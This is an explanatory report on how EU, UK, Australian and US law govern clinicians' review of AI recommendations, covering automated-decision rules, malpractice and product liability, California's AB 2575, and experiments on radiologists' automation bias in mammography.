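Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the person gives explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. For decisions based on health data, the exceptions are narrower and require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The usual legal ground for handling health data, that the data are necessary for medical care, is not enough.

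The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so one click by a doctor would not by itself take a decision outside the rule. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them does not count. The guidelines also give access to health services as an example of a significant effect.

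The EU Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, decided on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a lender a person's credit score, and the lender then refused that person a loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only an outline because it treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

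The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that if only the lender were treated as making a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not know how the score was produced.

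It is debatable how far the Court's reasoning applies to medicine. Suppose an outside company scores referrals to a heart clinic, and patients with low scores wait six months longer. If a nurse approves a score every 18 seconds and almost never changes one, the clinic draws strongly on the score. On the Court's reasoning, the company's scoring would be an automated decision based on health data, unlawful without explicit consent or a specific law. However, many hospitals run such software themselves and hold the data, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. The question would then be whether the nurse's involvement is real.

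The rate of agreement alone isn't enough to answer that question. A doctor might accept 98% of an accurate tool's recommendations whether they check all of them or none. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know whether the doctor looked at other information, how long they spent, and what they did with the recommendations that were wrong.

The antibiotic recommendation probably falls outside Article 22, because the doctor met the patient, could have chosen another drug and accepted a suggestion that agreed with the guideline. The doctor checked the suggestion poorly, but that does not make the decision solely automated. Article 22 is more relevant to systems that sort patients in bulk, where the person approving the result never sees the patient. Breaches of Article 22 carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is more than for breaches of Article 26.

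### What binds clinicians in the UK now

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Device law covers manufacturers, and professional regulators hold clinicians to the standards that apply to all their work. The General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors, considers them responsible for decisions they make when using AI. Its prescribing guidance requires doctors to have or take an adequate patient history, including any previous adverse reactions to medicines.

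That duty is more specific than anything in Article 14, and it does not mention AI. The doctor in the penicillin case would have fallen short of it by not asking about allergies. The guidance applies here because it describes what a doctor has to know before prescribing, whatever the source of the information.

NHS England instructs users to approve an AI scribe's output. An NHS safety standard also requires organisations in England that deploy health software, including hospitals, to have a clinical safety officer and to assess the hazards.

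UK data protection law has diverged slightly from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute a requirement that EU authorities put in guidance. The Act also loosened the restrictions on automated decisions, but largely kept them for decisions based on health data. British courts may consider SCHUFA but don't have to follow it.

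### What the UK's National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that an early call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that a main finding was that AI should augment clinical decisions, not replace them. The government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), reports that the Commission heard from more than 12,000 people over the year and found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided it came with meaningful human oversight, strong safety standards and transparency. In separate workshops for the Health Foundation, a charity, 78 members of the public put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition.

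The Commission's report of September 10, 2026 contains 44 recommendations. Those that matter most for oversight concern the conditions in which clinicians work. Under recommendation 28, contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state who delivers which risk controls, and under recommendation 33, providers should train staff to use AI (Mondaq, *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). The Commission wants to ensure that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). It also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for errors they cannot realistically manage.

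This is a sensible response to the weaknesses of clinician review because it reaches the hospitals and manufacturers that control the conditions of review. The Commission also recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed the recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The guidance could recommend usability tests with planted errors, which the FDA has so far left to developers.

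Some of the other proposals would rely more heavily on clinicians. The Commission wants new models to enter the NHS through staged authorisation, which the government compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and earn fuller approval through its performance in real use. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, and it is safer than a full launch on thin evidence. But supervisors would have to catch errors when least is known about which errors to expect. As with the monitoring the FDA is considering, a model could appear to do well partly because nobody noticed its mistakes.

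*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from ai@cam at Cambridge University, warns that, without care, a "human in the loop" becomes a superficial form of governance, in which a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped or settled. It suggests protecting human judgement with evidence requirements and limits on what AI can do. The Commission did not necessarily adopt these proposals.

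The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists the next steps. A working group that includes the MHRA, the hospital inspectorate, the NHS's litigation body and the professional regulators will clarify who is responsible for what. The health department and NHS England will develop a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for AI. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on planned software updates by December 2026.

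By spring 2027 the MHRA also plans to consult on which software counts as a device and to publish a roadmap for all the recommendations. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the government would then change the definitions and classification rules through secondary legislation, which is quicker than a new Act of Parliament. Professional regulators could move sooner, because they can revise their guidance without legislation. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports the Commission's view that health professionals need clarity on their responsibilities when they use AI. For now, British doctors have a general standard but no specific figure for how thoroughly to check an AI summary.

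### Australia's professional rules

Australia regulates clinician review of AI mainly through the practitioner. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with national boards for each profession, and its guidance, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, explains how the boards' existing codes of conduct apply to AI. The guidance covers doctors, nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and other registered professions.

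Australian guidance for health practitioners sets out five principles for using AI: accountability, understanding of the tool, transparency, informed consent, and ethical and legal issues. Accountability means that practitioners remain responsible for the care they give and must apply human judgement to any AI output, even if the Therapeutic Goods Administration has approved the tool. Practitioners who use AI scribes must check that the resulting records are accurate and relevant.

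Under the second principle, practitioners should understand a tool well enough to use it safely, which includes at least reading the product information on its intended use, its limitations, and how the developer trained and tested it. A doctor who uses two or three products can realistically do this if the companies publish the information, but a scribe that is not regulated as a medical device may come with very little of it. Under the remaining principles, practitioners should be open with patients about AI, obtain consent where a tool needs their personal data, and consider matters such as privacy, bias and insurance. Consent is especially important for scribes because recording a private conversation without it is a crime in some states.

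Gordon, Burrett and Etchegaray (2024), in *Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners*, summarise the guidance as making practitioners individually responsible for any AI they use in their work. The Medical Radiation Practice Board, which covers radiographers and related professions, uses stronger language. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* requires practitioners to be able to "assert effective control" over AI-supported systems. A radiographer can reject an output or stop using a product, but has no control over an update that changes how the software reads scans.

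Ahpra's guidance explains existing duties and does not create new ones, so a practitioner would answer to a tribunal for breaching the code of conduct. The national law governing the health professions makes approved codes admissible as evidence of appropriate professional conduct, which gives them more formal weight than the US Federation of State Medical Boards' report.

A separate government body, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, has published an AI Clinical Use Guide. It advises clinicians to learn what an AI tool is for and what evidence supports it before using it, check its output against their own clinical judgement, and watch for problems afterwards. The guide also refers clinicians to the Ahpra principles, as the Australian Chiropractors Association's *New AI guidelines to help practitioners with safe and ethical use* explains. The guide is advisory,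 but the Commission also writes the standards that hospitals must meet for accreditation, and those require hospitals to manage clinical risks, including risks from software.

In September 2024 the Australian federal government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including one on human control and intervention. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, so Australia has no planned counterpart to Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act.

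From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by Australia's federal Privacy Act, including private health services, must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. It therefore covers some software that only assists a clinician, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. A private hospital might have to disclose that software ranks its referrals even if a specialist reviews every ranking. But the disclosure would appear in a general policy, so patients would not learn from it that software had ranked their own referral.

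## Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrides wrong advice?

A clinician who follows wrong AI advice, or overrides correct advice, is liable if a reasonable clinician would have acted differently and the mistake injured the patient. The hospital and the software developer can also be liable, but patients usually have more trouble proving a case against them, and both can argue that the clinician should have caught the error.

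Much of the answer is prediction from older cases, because there appears to be no published court decision on whether a clinician was negligent for following or overriding a modern AI system. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) searched US case law and found only 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, much of it conventional. Most malpractice claims end in a settlement or dismissal that leaves no published ruling, so some disputes about AI may never have become public.

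### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty, that the care fell below the standard of care, and that this caused an injury with losses a court can compensate. A treating doctor owes the duty, so most cases depend on whether the care was substandard and whether that caused the injury.

In the United States, the patient normally needs an expert witness, usually a doctor from the same field, to tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what their profession customarily does, but following custom does not always protect them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

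Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may also come to include using AI. No particular adoption rate triggers that change, and even a tool that 80% of radiologists use could remain optional if good radiologists disagree about its value.

Claims that look strong often fail because the patient cannot prove that the clinician's error caused the injury. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient gets antibiotics four hours late. The patient's expert has to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the injury. Otherwise the claim fails, however careless the nurse was. Similarly, a doctor who approves an AI summary without reading it is not liable if reading it would not have changed the outcome. Negligence law therefore imposes liability for only the small share of poor reviews that cause a provable injury.

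### The follow-or-override grid

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes how the standard of care would apply to a doctor who receives AI advice. It sorts cases by whether the advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
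|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No injury | Injury, and probably liability |
| Standard care, but wrong | Injury, but probably no liability | No injury |
| Non-standard care, and right | No injury | Injury, but probably no liability |
| Non-standard care, and wrong | Injury, and probably liability | No injury |

The software's advice does not change the doctor's liability in any of the grid's scenarios. A doctor who gives standard care is probably not liable, even when the patient does badly, and a doctor who departs from standard care is probably liable if that harms the patient.

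Liability law may push doctors towards ordinary practice. Suppose a tool recommends an unusual drug dose for 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it helps those 90 but may face lawsuits from the other 10. If the doctor always ignores it, 90 patients miss out on better treatment, but probably none of them could win a claim. The doctor would be legally safer ignoring the tool, although patients as a group would do better if the doctor followed it (assuming the 10 injuries are no worse than the 90 missed benefits). Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm decisions the doctor would have made anyway, which gives up most of the value of a tool that can spot exceptions.

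The pressure may be weaker than the grid implies. Doctors often depart from standard care for good reasons, such as a patient's kidney disease, and a doctor who records the reason and gets informed consent is in a much better position than one who simply deferred to the software. Some states also protect a choice that a respectable minority of doctors would make. If the tool really is right 90% of the time, its advice should eventually become standard care. Those cases would then move to the top row, and rejecting the advice would become the risky choice.

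In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley reports that physicians should learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in its results.

The penicillin case could fit two rows of the grid. Amoxicillin is standard care for a chest infection, which suggests the second row, where a doctor who follows the advice is probably not liable. But it is not standard care for a man with a severe penicillin allergy, which puts the case in the bottom row. The right row depends on whether the doctor should have known about the allergy. A competent doctor asks about allergies before prescribing an antibiotic, so the doctor is probably liable. A patient's lawyer would concentrate on the doctor's failure to find out about the allergy, which the grid leaves out because it sorts decisions by what the doctor chose.

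### What mock jurors decide

Price, Gerke and Cohen reasoned from legal doctrine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how ordinary people judge the same situations. In their study, 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient then suffered harm. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

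Participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting advice to give standard care, as the grid predicts. But they did not similarly favor doctors who rejected advice to give a non-standard dose and gave the standard dose instead. Participants seem to have treated AI advice as a reason to follow it, even when it was unusual. If real jurors think the same way, doctors have less reason to fear following unusual advice than the grid suggests.

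Radiology allows a clearer test, because the software leaves a record that it marked something the radiologist dismissed. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,334 US adults as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In some versions the radiologist used none, and in others the software had either found the abnormality or missed it too.

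| Share of mock jurors siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, overriding a correct AI finding raised the share of participants who found the radiologist liable by 16.6 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. Agreeing with software that was also wrong gave the radiologist almost no protection, and the 6.3-point drop in the brain-bleed case was too small to distinguish from chance.

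Other versions also told participants how often the software was wrong. Participants learned that only 1% of the scans it passed as normal were abnormal if it had missed the abnormality, or that half of its warnings were false alarms if it had found it. Both facts made participants more lenient toward the radiologist, more clearly in the brain-bleed case. A jury that hears only that "the computer caught it" will probably overrate the software, so a radiologist's lawyer would want the false-alarm rate in evidence, which a hospital can supply only if it measures it.

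The results give radiologists a reason to accept AI marks they doubt. Calling a healthy woman back for more tests rarely leads to a lawsuit, while dismissing a mark that turns out to be cancer might. But a radiologist who accepts every mark is no longer reviewing the software. Some of the extra tests would find cancers, but many would only frighten healthy people.

Liability may also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI result. In a further experiment that Bernstein's group reported in *Nature Health* in 2026, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the software had flagged. About three-quarters of mock jurors found against a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI result already available, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI result. Reading twice takes longer, so a hospital that bought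 the software to save time may not want its radiologists to do it.

Mock jurors in these experiments read a page of text, without the days of evidence from opposing experts and the deliberation of a real trial. Most claims never reach a jury, though lawyers use their guesses about juries to decide what a settlement is worth. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how an AI warning changes a case than of how often patients would win.

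### What the man with the allergy must prove

The man who received amoxicillin could sue the doctor, the clinic, the company that made the summary tool and the company that made the antibiotic tool. Under US law, he would need to prove something different against each.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have asked about allergies, and he would have mentioned the reaction | Little, unless he knew of the allergy and had a chance to mention it |
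| Clinic | It is responsible for the doctor, or was itself careless about records, time or software | Showing that two-minute reviews or the link between the tools caused the injury |
| Summary developer | The software was defective or the company careless, and the omission caused the prescription | Showing a defect rather than one isolated error |
| Antibiotic tool developer | The tool should have asked for allergy information or warned that it was missing | The advice was reasonable on the information the tool received |

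The claim against the doctor is the simplest. The man does not need to understand how either product works, because the doctor's mistake was not asking about allergies, which doctors did long before AI existed. The doctor might reply that the summary listed none. That would help explain the mistake, but a ten-second question would have prevented it. If the man knew about his allergy and said nothing when the doctor named the drug, a jury in most states could reduce his damages to reflect his share of the fault.

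If the clinic employs the doctor, it is liable for the doctor's negligence. The man could also claim that the clinic itself was careless, because it left the reaction off the allergy list, allowed two minutes to review a sixty-page record and connected one tool to another without checking what information was lost between them. The missing allergy entry may be his strongest argument, since jurors can understand it without any evidence about AI. The connection between the tools is the most interesting, since it is possible that neither developer tested them together. A breach of AB 1979, California's new law on preserving clinicians' judgement, could support the claim that the clinic allowed too little time for review.

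The man could sue the developer of the summary software for negligence or under product liability law, which makes a seller responsible for a defective product even if the seller took care. Showing one bad summary is not enough in most states. His expert would probably need to identify a safer design that was practical at the time, such as software that searched hospital letters for drug reactions or displayed a notice that it had not. The expert would also need the company's test results, so this claim could cost far more to bring than the one against the doctor.

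The developer might reply that software is not a product. US courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods and been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. Courts have begun to treat software differently. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. A summary tool resembles both the book and the app, so the man would have a stronger claim if he challenged how the software selects information rather than the words of the summary.

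The claim against the antibiotic tool's developer is the weakest, unless the tool treated missing allergy information as "no allergies", a flaw the developer could easily have fixed.

FDA regulation could also affect these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Nearly all AI devices reached the market through an easier route, which gives their makers much less protection. A developer whose software is exempt from device law has no FDA decision to cite in its defense.

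### How the blame moves to the clinician

Developers and hospitals have two legal arguments that turn the clinician's review into a defence.

The first is superseding cause. When several people's mistakes contribute to one injury, each of them may be liable, but a later event sometimes relieves the person who made the first mistake of liability. Suppose a mechanic carelessly fits faulty brakes, and a thief then steals the car and deliberately drives it into a crowd. A court would probably treat the thief's act as the only legal cause because it is so extraordinary.

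A developer could argue that the doctor's failure to catch its error broke the chain of causation in the same way, but this argument is usually weak. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider, among other things, whether a reasonable person would find the later conduct highly unusual and whether the defendant had reason to expect it. Busy doctors miss errors often enough that a developer should expect it. The argument is stronger if the doctor's conduct was extreme, such as prescribing amoxicillin after the software displayed "severe penicillin allergy" in red. It is also stronger if the developer's contract made the clinic solely responsible for checking the output, because courts sometimes accept that responsibility has passed to someone else.

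An older case about ordinary software shows that a clinician's involvement does not automatically protect the software's maker from liability. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a hospital doctor meant to order continuous oxygen monitoring after surgery, but the ordering software did not schedule it as intended, and the patient suffered brain damage. In 2022, a federal appeals court revived the claim that the software's design was defective.

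The learned intermediary rule comes from cases about prescription drugs. In most US states, a drug company can meet its duty to warn about a drug's risks by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient, understands the drug and decides whether to prescribe it. Courts also apply the rule to many medical devices, and AI developers will probably ask them to apply it to software for clinicians.

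For that to work, the warning has to be adequate. A doctor learns almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes, please verify." If the summary developer knew that its software often missed drug reactions recorded in hospital letters, it should have said so. A doctor who read that warning would have had a good reason to ask about reactions. The rule also generally covers only failures to warn, so the man could still claim that the design was defective.

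The rule fits AI summaries worse than drugs. A doctor can weigh a drug's listed side effects against its benefits, but a doctor warned that a summary may have left something out still doesn't know what is missing. Developers can answer that doctors can always ask the patient or open the record, but this is much less true for a ten-year-old scan result that the patient never heard about than for an allergy.

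### California's attempt to bar the defence

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), lists medical diagnostics among the fields where automated systems can make critical errors. The law still lets a company argue that a doctor should have stopped the AI.

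AB 2575 would have closed part of that gap. Under the final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a defendant that "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. The clause would have covered hospitals as well as developers.

California generally bars hospitals from employing doctors, so many doctors who work in them are independent, and the hospital is not automatically liable for their mistakes. A hospital that chose a faulty sepsis tool could argue that an independent doctor's failure to override it broke the chain of causation between the hospital's choice and the patient's injury.

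Under the clause, a defendant could still dispute causation or foreseeability, ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the doctor, and present evidence of reasonable precautions, including clear disclosures about the system's risks and limits. LegiScan's *Health care services* (2026) shows that the June draft did not mention precautions. Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* reports that developers asked for the language on precautions and that Assemblymember Liz Ortega, the bill's author, planned to accept it.

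Early drafts of the clause covered anyone who "used" AI (CalMatters, 2026), which could have included the doctor. In the final version, lawmakers replaced "used" with "selected, or deployed" and exempted malpractice suits against licensed people who provide direct care. A doctor in solo practice who chose a tool could therefore still have raised the defence.

Suppose the man with the allergy wins $400,000 for medical bills and lost income and $200,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the doctor, 25% to the clinic and 15% to the summary developer. In California, each can owe the man the whole $400,000, and any that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others. Each owes only its own share of the $200,000, so the developer owes $30,000. If the developer persuades the jury that the doctor's failure to override was a superseding cause, it owes nothing.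 AB 2575 would have ruled out that result, but the developer could still have argued that its share was 5% instead of 15%.

The main argument for the clause is that it would have put some of the cost of errors on the companies best placed to prevent them. Ortega told Capitol Weekly that health workers face a "double bind", in which they are blamed for following a wrong output and risk retaliation for overriding it. The California Nurses Association (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, said it would stop companies from scapegoating a health worker who had used the tool. A company that can't put the whole blame on the doctor also has more reason to fix a known fault instead of adding another warning.

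Opponents included hospitals, device makers and the California Medical Association, even though the association's members might have gained from the clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) quotes the opposing coalition's complaint that the bill would "create perverse liability incentives", but quotes no explanation of those incentives. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators, calls the liability provisions unprecedented, but its example concerns a different part of the bill. It argues that a hospital could face liability for disciplining a clinician who wrongly overrode a tool.

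That concern was reasonable, and the final text partly addressed it. The ban on retaliation applied only if an employer punished someone "based solely" on a decision to override or rely on the AI, and clinicians still had to meet the standard of care. After the senators' letter of August 18, lawmakers amended the bill three more times that month, and they removed the disclosure requirements that the letter criticised.

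A better objection to the liability clause is that it would have done little. Judges and juries should already reject most superseding-cause arguments, because it is foreseeable that a clinician will miss an error. Defendants would have argued instead about how to divide the fault, which the clause allowed. The learned intermediary rule would probably have survived too, since the bill kept all other affirmative defences. But even a weak defence costs a patient money to fight, and it may persuade a lawyer not to sue the developer. On balance, the clause looks like a modest improvement for patients.

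Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, over its provisions on retaliation. He objected to the "solely based on" test and to having the labour commissioner judge clinical standards. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that his veto message does not discuss the liability clause. Holland & Knight reports that he praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to them, so a future bill with only the liability clause might do better.

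### Contracts and the doctors' lobby

A contract can change who pays the damages after a jury has divided the blame. Some software vendors ask hospitals to sign indemnification clauses, in which the hospital promises to pay the vendor's legal costs and damages. If the clinic in the allergy case signed one, it could have to pay the developer's share as well as its own. The man would still receive his money, but the developer would lose much of its financial reason to fix the software.

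The American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework on October 29, 2026. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets these clauses. Dividing responsibility according to control makes sense. The developer controls the design, the hospital controls staffing and the choice of tools, and the doctor controls what happens in the consultation.

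The AMA has also told the White House that it wants liability apportioned appropriately and physicians' liability for AI errors limited. These aims can conflict. If the law limits what a doctor owes but leaves claims against developers as hard to prove as they are now, some patients will recover less. Doctors would also have less reason to check the AI's advice. A limit would be fairer if it applied only to faults a doctor could not have found, such as a sepsis model's poor performance across thousands of patients, and not to those a doctor could have found, such as a failure to ask about allergies.

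Congress could set national liability rules, since federal law can override state malpractice law. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a physician, released a draft PATIENT AI Act on the same day as the AMA's framework. Because it is a draft, it does not currently change anyone's liability.

### The European Union's new product liability law

European patients will soon have an easier claim against developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

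The directive also makes claims easier for patients to prove. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the injury came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

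Delays to the AI Act weaken one of them. A developer can't breach the Act's human oversight rules for medical devices before those rules apply in August 2028. Until then, patients will have to rely on breaches of device law or other safety rules already in force.

The directive gives patients roughly the protection that AB 2575 would have given Californians. If a defective product and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the company's liability to the patient is not reduced. The summary developer could not reduce what it owed the man by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the missing allergy. After paying him in full, it could try to recover part of the money from the doctor or clinic under national law. The directive goes further than AB 2575, which would still have let a California jury reduce the developer's share of damages for pain and suffering.

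The new rules cover products, so they don't make doctors strictly liable for their care. In the 2011 *Dutrueux* case, the EU Court of Justice held that the earlier directive did not cover a French hospital whose heated mattress burned a patient during surgery, because the hospital was only using the mattress. Countries could set their own rules for hospitals, as France did. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against clinicians still depend on national law. In Germany, for example, courts generally presume that a doctor's gross error caused the injury, which would help a patient whose doctor never asked about allergies.

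Developers may still argue about what counts as a defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. A developer could argue that an AI summary is information, like the column, but a patient could reply that the defect is in the software that left something out of the summary.

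December 9 is also the deadline for member states to change their laws. If a country misses it, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A product on sale before that date stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. A major update to an LLM might qualify, so the date of the update could decide which law applies.

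### The United Kingdom

English law judges a doctor by the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. A court can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. A doctor could probably find colleagues who rely on AI summaries without reading the whole record, but would find it much harder to find responsible doctors who prescribe penicillin without asking about allergies.

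The patient would usually claim against the NHS, not the doctor. An NHS hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and a state-backed scheme pays the damages. A similar scheme has covered general practitioners' NHS work in England since 2019. British doctors therefore face less financial risk than American ones, though the General Medical Council can still investigate them.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. The taskforce thinks existing law can deal with most of them. AI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue the software, and courts must decide which person or company is responsible. A professional can be negligent in how they use AI and, in some circumstances, for not using it. The taskforce's statements do not bind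 courts, but lawyers take them seriously because a High Court judge adopted its 2019 analysis of cryptocurrency within weeks.

The statement can't settle how the *Bolam* test applies to a particular AI tool, because that depends on what responsible doctors do. The working group set up after the National Commission's report has not yet defined who is responsible for what.

Product claims are harder in Great Britain than they will be in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old European directive and does not clearly cover software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Until Parliament changes it, a British patient injured by a faulty summary may have to prove negligence against a developer, while a patient injured by the same software in Ireland may only have to prove a defect.

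## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI recommendations?

In experiments, clinicians have caught between about a fifth and nine-tenths of wrong AI recommendations. Experienced clinicians usually do better than trainees, and gross errors seem easier to catch than plausible ones. Nobody has good figures for ordinary practice, because hospitals usually learn that a recommendation was wrong only when someone catches it or a patient is harmed. Researchers therefore plant errors or choose cases that the software got wrong, so participants see far more errors than they would at work.

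### The 2023 mammography experiment

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that for screening runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer). Women graded 1 or 2 go back to routine screening, and those graded 4 or 5 normally have a biopsy.

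The suggested grades for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade for 19.8% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 24.8%, and very experienced ones for 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, a commission error that would lead to more biopsies of healthy women in a clinic.

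Wrong advice clearly misled even the experts, but the fall from 80% probably overstates how much. The researchers did not test the same radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. The radiologists got about one grade in five wrong even when the system suggested the correct one, so they would presumably have misgraded some of the 12 without AI. A wrong grade also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the advice, since they could reject a mistaken 5 and still choose a mistaken 4. Counting only exact matches as correct is also strict, because confusing a 1 with a 2 changes nothing for the woman.

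The AI's 30% error rate is also unrealistic, because a screening clinic would soon stop using a system that got so many grades wrong. It's hard to say whether the study overstates or understates how often clinicians catch errors in practice. Readers who noticed several mistakes may have become suspicious and checked harder, in which case they would catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic where errors are rarer. But the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and they may take more care when one does.

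### Reading with and without the software

Two experiments from 2026 include the comparison that the 2023 one lacks. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The product's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was wrong in 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and marking suspicious areas in 14 women without cancer.

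Of the cancers that the software missed, the typical reader found 71% when reading alone and 39% when using the software. Out of 14 cancers, that is about ten compared with five or six.

The software's false marks did less damage than the cancers it missed. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly marked women without the software and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks with suspicion scores of 10% or 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to call the woman back for tests before they saw the marks, and two did afterwards. The low scores may have reassured readers.

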